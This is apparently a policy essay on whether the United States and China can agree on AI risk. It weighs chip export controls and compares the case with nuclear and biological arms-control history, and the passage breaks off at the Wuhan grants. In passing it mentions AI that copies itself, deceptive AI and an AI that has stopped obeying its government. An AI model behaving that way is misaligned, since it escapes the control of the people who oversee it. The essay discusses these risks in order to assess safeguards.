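Export controls are Beijing's main grievance about American AI policy, and Chinese officials raise them in almost every discussion of AI safety. In June 2026 the Commerce Ministry complained again that the United States was abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

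The newest US restrictions, issued on 16 November, are aimed at Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad. American rules already limited the sale of these chips to China, but a Chinese company could train its models on them in a data centre in Malaysia or Thailand. According to a law firm's analysis, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another restricted country. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation chips can do. That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).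 Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of such chips.

Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot escape the limit by splitting an order between them. If a data centre refuses to say who its customers are, the supplier must assume the worst. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil need a licence unless the recipient is an American company that files monthly reports. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days to get a licence.

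The Chinese Foreign Ministry called US chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion" and said they went against what the two sides had agreed (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

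The rule took effect on 19 November, the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department said that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on it. Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the AI talks with China, so in the same week his department was offering Beijing cooperation on AI safety and cutting off its computing power.

Xi went ahead with the meeting anyway. He gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport, and the Chinese account of the talks promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explained Xi's approach in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. She thought officials in Beijing blamed the new rule on divisions inside the administration and saw Trump himself as their best hope of preventing more rules. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing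 China’s access to AI chips*, Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, also saw "departmental power struggles" behind the rule, but he considered it part of a wider policy of containment.

So one country can restrict another while seeking its cooperation, at least for a while and for modest purposes. An incident channel is useful to Beijing whether or not it can rent American chips. Pressure may even help. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that China seemed more willing to discuss an agreement as it appeared to fall behind.

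A limit on AI development would be much harder to combine with chip controls. A freeze at current levels would lock in a gap that Beijing believes Washington created unfairly. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. If China succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for restraint and will find it harder to track how much compute China has. American officials could reply that without the controls, China would already have caught up and would have even less reason to negotiate. Relaxing the controls is one of the few things Washington could offer that Beijing clearly wants, but Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would go on restricting sales of advanced chips.

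### Is the concern about safety sincere?

The best evidence of Beijing's sincerity is that Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control in 2024, well before the current talks, in guidance meant mainly for Chinese companies. A party that wants to control everything also has an obvious reason to fear an AI that nobody can control. Chan thinks Beijing is growing more concerned, and says it is watching American accidents such as the Hugging Face attack very closely. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government, although that is evidence only of the fears Chen described.

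Others see the safety talk as a tactic. It lets China present itself as responsible and the United States as reckless, and Chinese leaders often combine it with demands to end chip controls. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) reports that Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, concluded from Chen's article that Beijing approaches AI safety as a contest with adversaries and not out of concern for humanity. The strongest evidence for this view is the gap between what Beijing says about safety and what it requires of companies. Beijing can make companies test chatbots for political errors, so it could also make them test whether chatbots help users build biological weapons, but it had not done so when Zhang and colleagues wrote. Slow regulation does not prove bad faith, though, since Washington has no such requirement either and many Americans who fear AI are sincere.

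There may also be no single Chinese view. The Ministry of State Security worries about foreign enemies, the Foreign Ministry promotes the UN, the Commerce Ministry fights chip controls, and the technical bodies behind the Framework write about AI that copies itself. These differences partly reflect each agency's job and do not necessarily mean the agencies disagree. The internet regulator, whose magazine published Chen's article, released its own warning about deceptive AI the next day.

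On this evidence, Beijing seems to take loss of control seriously as a future possibility but to give it a lower priority than political stability and catching up with the United States. If so, it might agree to share warnings and compare tests, but it would be unlikely to give up much progress in AI to reduce a danger it considers distant.

China's laws may be a better test of its priorities. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. If the law requires developers to test for catastrophic risks and hold back models that fail, Beijing will have placed a burden on its own companies that would be hard to explain as diplomacy. A ban on publishing the weights of a powerful model would be more ambiguous, because Beijing might only want to keep the technology from foreigners.

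## What does nuclear arms control show?

Supporters of an AI agreement with China often point to the Cold War. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had found a way to negotiate nuclear arms control, and that AI "demands nothing less from Trump and Xi". But Reagan and Gorbachev's negotiations followed a quarter of a century of smaller agreements, several of them disappointing. The United States also has a shorter and less encouraging record on nuclear arms control with China than it had with the Soviet Union.

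### The hotline

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and their leaders had no quick way to reach each other. According to *In Case of Emergency* (Maranzani, 2013), it took more than 12 hours to process a message from Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet premier. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled that his embassy handed its coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles, he announced it on Moscow radio, partly because a broadcast was faster than a telegram.

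Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, suggested a direct line in 1958. Washington formally proposed one in April 1962, but the talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis made the need clear. The two governments signed the agreement in June 1963. They chose a teletype, which prints typed messages, because a telephone call seemed more likely to produce outbursts, clumsy phrases and mistranslations. A written message also gave the other side time to think.

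Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count 11 known episodes in which either side used the hotline during the Cold War. They studied the first, during the June 1967 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages in six days, with mixed results.

The line worked best on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. Johnson told Kosygin what had happened and that American aircraft were on their way to investigate, so that Moscow would not misread the flights. Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson so. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten Soviet action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. The Americans replied calmly, without threatening back, and the two sides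 exchanged six messages in little more than three hours. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to that level-headed reply.

They conclude that a hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, because leaders can exchange messages faster than their staff can supply them with facts. On 10 June, for example, a Soviet intelligence officer arranged a lunch to find out how the Americans would react if Moscow intervened, but the crisis was over by the time the lunch ended. Neither side used the line in the three weeks before the war, when a message might have helped most.

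The Liberty message is the best model for AI. A government that could promptly tell its rival that an intrusion was an accident, and what it was doing about it, might prevent a dangerous misreading. But this works only if the rival answers. The United States and China agreed in 2007 to set up a line between their defence ministries. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, and Beijing declined. The new AI incident channel could fail in the same way, even if the equipment works.

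### Scientists and the test ban

In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Seven were American, three were Soviet and one, the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, was Chinese. The Pugwash conferences became a regular unofficial channel between the Western and Soviet blocs, though Chinese scientists stopped attending after 1960 and returned only in the 1980s.

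The scientists' most concrete contribution to a test ban was a way to monitor underground explosions. Seismometers could detect these explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could operate in each other's countries without foreign staff. That December, Khrushchev offered to accept three of them.

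Khrushchev also offered up to three on-site inspections a year, while Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from seismology. Informal contacts had made the dispute worse, because they led Khrushchev to believe that Washington would settle for two or three, and he felt cheated when it didn't. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It didn't cover underground tests, the only kind that would have required inspections.

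The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new weapons. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after signing it.

Scholars disagree about how much credit the scientists deserve. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that contacts between scientists influenced Soviet policy on testing and missile defence, but that this depended on whether the Soviet scientists could reach the leadership. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the peace movement, gives more weight to public protest over fallout. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened both leaders into wanting an agreement. The scientists made a test ban easier to design but could not settle the dispute over whether to allow three inspections or seven, and it is hard to show that they caused the ban.

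### Limits on what satellites could count

American scientists and officials spent much of the 1960s trying to persuade their Soviet counterparts that missile defences were dangerous because if one side could shoot down incoming missiles, the other would build more of them. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected this argument when he met President Johnson in New Jersey in June 1967, but his government had accepted it by May 1972, when the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The treaty limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and they lowered the limit to one site in 1974.

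On the same day, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years, with 1,054 on land for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Neither agreement provided for inspectors. Each side would check the other mainly with its own satellites, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers.

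When governments limit only the weapons they can count, they tend to compete in what the limits leave out. Satellites could count missile silos, which are large and fixed, but they could not see how many warheads a missile carried, and SALT did not limit warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union put several warheads on each missile and added thousands during the 1970s while keeping to the agreement.

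Satellites detected one major violation of the ABM Treaty. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Despite clear evidence, the Soviet government denied the breach until 1989, when, after a change of leadership, it admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to build its own missile defences.

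### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them, 846 American and 1,846 Soviet.

Moscow had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, but Gorbachev accepted them. Each side could make 185 short-notice visits over 13 years, with 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five. Visits to check the original lists and watch missiles being destroyed brought the total to several hundred. Each side also kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet Union was still allowed to make a long-range missile, the SS-25, that closely resembled part of the banned SS-20.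 The American inspectors outside the Votkinsk plant therefore had an X-ray machine that could scan a section of each container and show which missile was inside.

The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Trump administration withdrew in August 2019, also complaining that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked. Inspectors might not have caught the Russian missile, since they could visit only sites on an agreed list, but a permanent ban with temporary inspections was still a weak design.

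The INF Treaty shows that rivals can accept very intrusive inspections, even at a factory that makes legal missiles similar to the banned ones. It also shows how much depends on who is in power, since Gorbachev agreed to inspections his predecessors had refused, and no inspection technology invented in the 1980s explains the change.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put American seismometers around the main Soviet nuclear test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and Soviet ones near the American site in Nevada. The two governments had failed for almost 30 years to arrange such monitoring. Gorbachev had suspended Soviet tests in August 1985 and invited Washington to do the same, but the Reagan administration refused, partly because it wanted to keep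 testing and partly because it said that nobody could verify a ban.

American seismologists had their first instruments running in Kazakhstan by July. They found that the hard rock there carried vibrations so well that stations inside the country could pick up quite small explosions. In 1987 Soviet engineers set off chemical explosions of known size so that the Americans could calibrate their equipment.

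The project could not prove that a complete test ban could be verified, since a country might muffle a small test by setting it off in a large cavity. Moscow controlled access, and when it resumed testing in February 1987 it made the Americans turn off their instruments during the explosions. But the project disproved the claim that the Soviet Union would never let foreigners monitor its test site from nearby. In 1988 the two governments themselves measured explosions at each other's test sites.

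Official scientists had been doing similar work more slowly. According to Daley, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. He thinks this is good evidence that technical work can come before political agreement, but he doesn't think there is as much time with AI. He suggests short trials, perhaps unofficial at first, of what a monitoring system can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

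### The American and Chinese record

American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began exchanges in 1994. The American side included Los Alamos, and the main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. The laboratories worked on protecting nuclear material from theft with locks, sensors and accurate inventories, and they demonstrated the equipment together at an institute in Beijing in July 1998.

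The exchanges collapsed the following year. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report that accused China of stealing design information on seven American warheads and described scientific exchange as one of the channels for spying. That month American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the US government said was a mistake, and China suspended arms control talks.

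Beijing denied the Cox Report's accusations, and scholars at Stanford University published a critique that found several errors and unsupported claims. The most serious alleged theft concerned the W-88, a modern submarine warhead, but the document that alarmed American intelligence dated from 1988, six years before the exchanges began. Even so, hardly anyone in Washington would defend a programme that brought Chinese and American weapons scientists together.

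Cooperation on nuclear security slowly resumed. The two countries opened a training centre near Beijing in 2016, and in 2017 their scientists converted a research reactor in Ghana to use uranium unsuitable for bombs. Both governments saw the benefit of keeping bomb material from terrorists, but they had still lost years of work to the suspicion of spying. The same suspicion could end exchanges on AI safety, even if the leak that caused it came from somewhere else.

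Talks about the two countries' own arsenals have gone less well. Officials met in November 2023. Sun Xiaobo, who now also handles AI at the Chinese Foreign Ministry, led the Chinese side. In July 2024 Beijing suspended the talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Lima statement came four months later, so a suspension of talks does not rule out a narrow promise by the leaders.

Gerald Brown of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China has treated nuclear talks as a way to win concessions over Taiwan (*US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, CNN via Scripps News, October 2026). Washington, too, has cut off nuclear talks for political reasons, as when it ended its strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

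New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. China had about 620 warheads in July, according to an estimate in Mint's *US, China discuss visits to nuclear sites*, compared with about 5,000 for the United States. Beijing has long cited this gap to explain why it will not discuss limits.

The United States and China did talk quietly during the year, mostly on the sidelines of meetings of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. One subject was an American accusation that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test in June 2020, with a force equal to about ten tons of TNT. Washington says China muffled the explosion in an underground cavity, a method that opponents of a full test ban had warned about before 1963. American scientists have since set off a 16-ton chemical explosion underground in Nevada to check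 that their instruments could detect such a test.

CNN also reported that Chinese officials had suggested that the United States and China visit each other's nuclear laboratories, which would partly revive the contacts of the 1990s. But senior Chinese officials denied making the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). Some former American officials told CNN that even a real offer might have been meant only to improve the mood before a summit.

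On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, found that the declaration gave no timetable and did not mention negotiations to cut arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat his usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates. This is weak evidence that China's position has changed, because Trump said the same day that when he asks Beijing to stop building weapons, it asks whether he will give up 2,000 of his.

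The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) reports a Chinese view that Washington criticises China for refusing to talk but has never taken Chinese concerns seriously. Americans make much the same complaint about China. The US–Soviet agreements are a poor guide to what Beijing will accept, because China has never agreed to limit the size of its arsenal.

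### Does the comparison with AI hold?

A trained model, unlike a missile, is a file that anyone with access can copy. An AI version of the INF Treaty could require a company to delete a dangerous model, but nobody could be certain that every copy was gone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. There is no equivalent test that shows, before any harm occurs, that an AI system is dangerous.

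The chips that train a model are easier to count, and they need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A limit on AI would therefore probably be a limit on compute. But a cap on training compute could become as loose as SALT's cap on launchers became once each missile carried several warheads. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each chip, and they can improve a finished model's answers by giving it more time to reason.

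Governments owned the missiles, whereas private companies own nearly all frontier AI models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that the leading AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. That difference in speed is real, but private ownership alone does not prevent arms control. The American factory in Magna, Utah, that had Soviet inspectors at its gate belonged to a private company, Hercules. However, Hercules sold its missiles mainly to the US government, which made the company easier to persuade than an AI laboratory with millions of customers and several competitors.

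AI's many civilian uses are a bigger obstacle. Destroying the missiles deprived hardly anyone outside the armed forces of anything, but the data centre that trains a dangerous model may also serve hospitals, banks and spies. Nuclear power has a similar problem, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for some proposals on AI, has inspected civilian reactors for decades. Daley places AI between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same tank can brew beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. An inspector who checked how a laboratory used its chips might also learn how it trains its best models. AI inspections need something like the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, which let inspectors check one fact about a missile without opening its container. Daley warns that nobody has shown this can be done for AI against a hostile state.

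In his view, better monitoring may not settle the matter, because it also makes spying easier. A country that fears espionage will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is cheating, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access. The argument over three or seven inspections followed this pattern, and AI would probably make the problem worse by extracting more secrets from the same data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also predicts that governments will accept only checks that are less burdensome than those for nuclear weapons, at least until they take the danger of AI as seriously.

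Nuclear tests and AI training runs differ less in how easy they are to detect than people sometimes suggest. Small underground tests were hard to identify in 1963 and governments still argue about them, while a large training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. The time left to respond after detection matters more. A country that tests a new bomb still has to build an arsenal, but a company can copy and use a new model as soon as it is finished. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to detect a forbidden run while it was still under way. It also could not safely follow the 1963 compromise of leaving out whatever was hardest to check, because those activities might be the most dangerous.

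The last difference is the balance of power. SALT came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, when each country could destroy the other whatever either did. The United States is ahead in AI, and China might refuse a freeze for the same reason it refuses one on warheads. Daley accepts that a government expecting its lead to become permanent would have little reason even to warn others of its training runs. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) starts from the premise that AI could greatly amplify a state's power, which is also the main reason a leading state would give for rejecting limits.

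The hotline and the partial test ban did not require parity. When the two sides agreed to them in 1963, the United States had more than five times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Both could accept these measures because neither changed who was ahead. This is the most useful lesson for Washington and Beijing, and a reason to prefer incident warnings, shared testing methods and trials of monitoring equipment to a cap on AI capability. The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s suggest that such work also needs political protection, preferably in place before any spy scandal.

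The nuclear analogy is least helpful on loss of control. A missile stays in its silo until someone launches it, so deterrence could prevent war as long as both governments feared retaliation. Threatening Beijing would not restrain an AI that had stopped obeying it. The closest nuclear parallels are accidental launches and stolen bomb material. Rivals have found it easier to cooperate on those than on the size of their arsenals, because neither gains from the other's accident.

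## What does biological arms control show?

The record on biological weapons may be a better guide to AI than the record on nuclear weapons. Medicine and germ warfare need much the same equipment and training. Companies and universities do much of the biological research, and they guard their methods from competitors as well as from foreign spies. Outsiders also have little to count. A weapons laboratory can look like any other from above, and a country can start with a small stockpile because germs multiply.

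Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, writes that people who first tried to control biological weapons even considered restricting breweries, which use similar equipment. To show what can go wrong when a government relies on clues from outside, he cites the US bombing of a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, which was based on satellite images and a soil sample. That evidence proved weak. The United States suspected nerve gas rather than germs, but a drug factory is just as hard to judge from a distance in either case.

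### Nixon's renunciation

On 25 November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defensive work such as vaccines. He explained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He also supported the principles of a British draft of an international ban. In February 1970 he also renounced toxin weapons, which use poisons made by living things. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its entire stockpile, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology.

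Nixon gave up little that he needed when he renounced biological weapons. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons act slowly and depend on the weather. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, also argued that it made no sense for a rich country to perfect a cheap weapon that poorer ones could copy. Nixon did not wait for other countries to disarm or for a way to check on them, but he said American intelligence agencies would keep watching their programmes.

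Meselson's argument applies to some decisions about AI, although hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing thinks AI is as dispensable as biological weapons. For example, a government gains little if one of its companies publishes a model that is good at designing pathogens, because the model would most help people who could not have designed one without it.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It had 189 member states by September 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). Members promise never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification. Legality therefore depends on purpose, so a laboratory that tests vaccines can legally keep a vial of anthrax.

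The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspections, and Fluegel (2025) calls it "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings" in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each block an investigation.

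The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it from the start. In the early 1970s its leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian drug industry. Together with military laboratories, Biopreparat developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. By some estimates, the programme employed about 60,000 people at its height in the 1980s. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

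On 2 April 1979 a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg, in the Urals) accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, killing at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and several Western scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in May 1992 that the military had been responsible. Meselson then led a team that worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

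Even after an accident killed dozens of people in a large city, outside experts argued for more than a decade about whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The best evidence of the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in 1989.

### The inspections of the 1990s

American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, but their hosts hid much of what the experts had come to see. In September 1992 Yeltsin's government promised to end the biological weapons programme and agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain, first to civilian sites and later to military ones.

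The visits soon led to a dispute. Because they were reciprocal, Russian inspectors went to plants belonging to Pfizer, an American drug company, and claimed to have found signs of a weapons programme there. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the exchange gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. The US State Department still says that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. The department has also questioned whether China fully dismantled an older programme, which China says it never had.

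UN inspectors did better in Iraq, but they had powers that only a defeated country would accept. After the Gulf War of 1991 they could go almost anywhere, yet Iraq did not admit until 1995 that it had made biological weapons. An important clue came from purchase records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals could have used. Inspectors learned more from the records than from the fermentation tanks, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to track AI chips.

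### Why Washington rejected a protocol

In 1995, diplomats in Geneva began negotiating a binding protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required countries to declare certain biological sites and accept visits to some of them. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft. More than 50 of the roughly 55 participating countries had just backed it as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported that diplomats suspected some delegations had endorsed it only to "score cheap points", because they expected Washington to reject it.

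Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, did so on 25 July, and the talks collapsed. He gave several reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001):

- The United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and they changed so often that no list would stay accurate. Inspectors would see a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries that were unlikely to cheat.
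- Even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce accurate or complete information.
- Visits could expose American defences against biological attack. They could also expose company secrets, since a plant's capacity reveals the size of its market and the layout of its equipment may reveal why it is efficient.
- A company that used its right to withhold information might look guilty, and a competitor or a hostile government could exploit this.

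Mahley also explained that inspections suited chemical weapons better because the main ingredients of nerve gas are so corrosive and toxic that only a limited number of recognisable plants make them. Inspectors can list and visit every one, and a plant missing from the list is suspicious in itself.

AI falls on both sides of this distinction. The data centres that train frontier models are few enough to list, but searching for copies of a forbidden model would be more like inspecting the tens of thousands of laboratories Mahley described.

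His objections were serious, but he judged the protocol by a standard its supporters had never claimed it would meet. They wanted visits to make any government considering cheating less confident that it could keep the secret, and did not expect them to catch every cheat. Washington also had secrets of its own. In September 2001 The New York Times revealed that American agencies had built a small germ factory in Nevada to see how easily terrorists could build one, and had tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government called this work defensive and legal, but inspectors would have asked about it.

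The talks might have failed even without American opposition. Some countries wanted an end to export controls on biotechnology, and Mahley quoted one delegation's demand that members dissolve such controls once the protocol took effect. Beijing makes a similar complaint about export controls on chips today, so AI negotiators should expect the same argument.

### The talks in 2026

Verification made little progress for two decades. In September 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". According to Fluegel, Russia called the idea "brilliant", but by December the United States had taken no further action. The Trench's *a very thin gruel indeed* points out that no official text of the prepared speech seems to be available, so it is unclear whether the rest of the government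 had approved the proposal. Fluegel adds that no specialist expects AI alone to close the gap in verification. Software might detect suspicious patterns in purchases or publications, but it would have the same difficulty as a human inspector in telling what a laboratory is for.

Official talks had resumed after a conference in 2022 set up a working group. When the group met in Geneva in August 2026, American diplomats raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the passage on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They also proposed deleting a reference to the Tianjin guidelines for biologists, one of the few recent products of American and Chinese cooperation on biosecurity. Tianjin University had developed the guidelines with Johns Hopkins University and an international network of science academies. China replied that earlier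 drafts had the group "endorse" the guidelines and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

By the end of the penultimate session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft report, including almost all the points on verification (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). But the verification points only set out what a later group might discuss. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) found members still deeply divided over export controls. Every member must agree to the final report, and Russia and Iran have raised objections. The last session opens on 7 December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without agreement.

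### A cheater and a norm

The Soviet programme supports the main objection to an AI treaty that nobody can check. The United States destroyed its weapons while the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological arsenal in history. It never used that arsenal in a war, so it is hard to say how much it gained. A country that secretly trained a forbidden AI model could benefit from it every day, even in peacetime, by using it for research or spying.

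Supporters of the convention point out that few countries followed the Soviet example. Biological weapons never became as common as many experts had feared, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. No government today admits to having them. Even the Soviet leaders felt they had to hide theirs, so a single defector could do them great damage.

Lewis offers a less flattering explanation, that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use and may infect the attacker. If he is right, countries mostly kept a promise to give up something they did not want, which is little evidence of whether they would give up powerful AI. The two explanations are compatible, since a norm is easier to keep when breaking it brings little benefit. An AI that nobody could control would also be a poor weapon, but this would deter a government only if it recognised the danger before building the AI.

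Lewis doubts that Beijing sees the danger in the way an agreement would require. He also suspects that it might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. He recalls that in talks on conventional arms, China proposed limits that would have covered American weapons but not its own. He advises keeping the number of countries small and not starting at the UN. The working group's experience supports this advice, because its rules let one unwilling member hold up all the rest.

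### Scientists who stopped themselves

In 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and ten colleagues asked biologists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a common bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

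In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most experiments with recombinant DNA, with stricter precautions for the riskier ones. One precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The following year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made similar rules a condition of its grants.

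The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet biologists attended the meeting while their government was secretly starting to apply the new methods to pathogens.

A more recent case involved Chinese scientists from the beginning. In December 2024, 38 researchers, several of them at Chinese institutions, warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left or right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not recognise a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

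The researchers thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try to make them, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed it was safe. Some of the researchers had been working towards mirror cells themselves.

Agreement was possible partly because it required people to give up so little. No company sold mirror bacteria and no army wanted them. Scientists could keep working on the most useful part of the field, mirror-image molecules, which may make long-lasting drugs and cannot reproduce. At Asilomar, the pause was short, the field was small and a few public funders could enforce the rules. In both cases, the scientists could also describe quite precisely what they wanted to avoid, and the danger was much the same for every country.

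AI companies have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on the technology they would have to restrain, their researchers disagree about the danger, and no obvious line separates a safe model from an unsafe one. The mirror life agreement is also untested, since nobody can make mirror life yet. The agreement suggests that scientists should look for AI projects that everybody considers dangerous and nobody profits from yet.

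### The Wuhan grants

From 2014 the NIH funded EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, to study bat coronaviruses that might infect people. EcoHealth passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Working in China made sense because the SARS epidemic had begun there in 2002 and many of the bats that carry related viruses live there.

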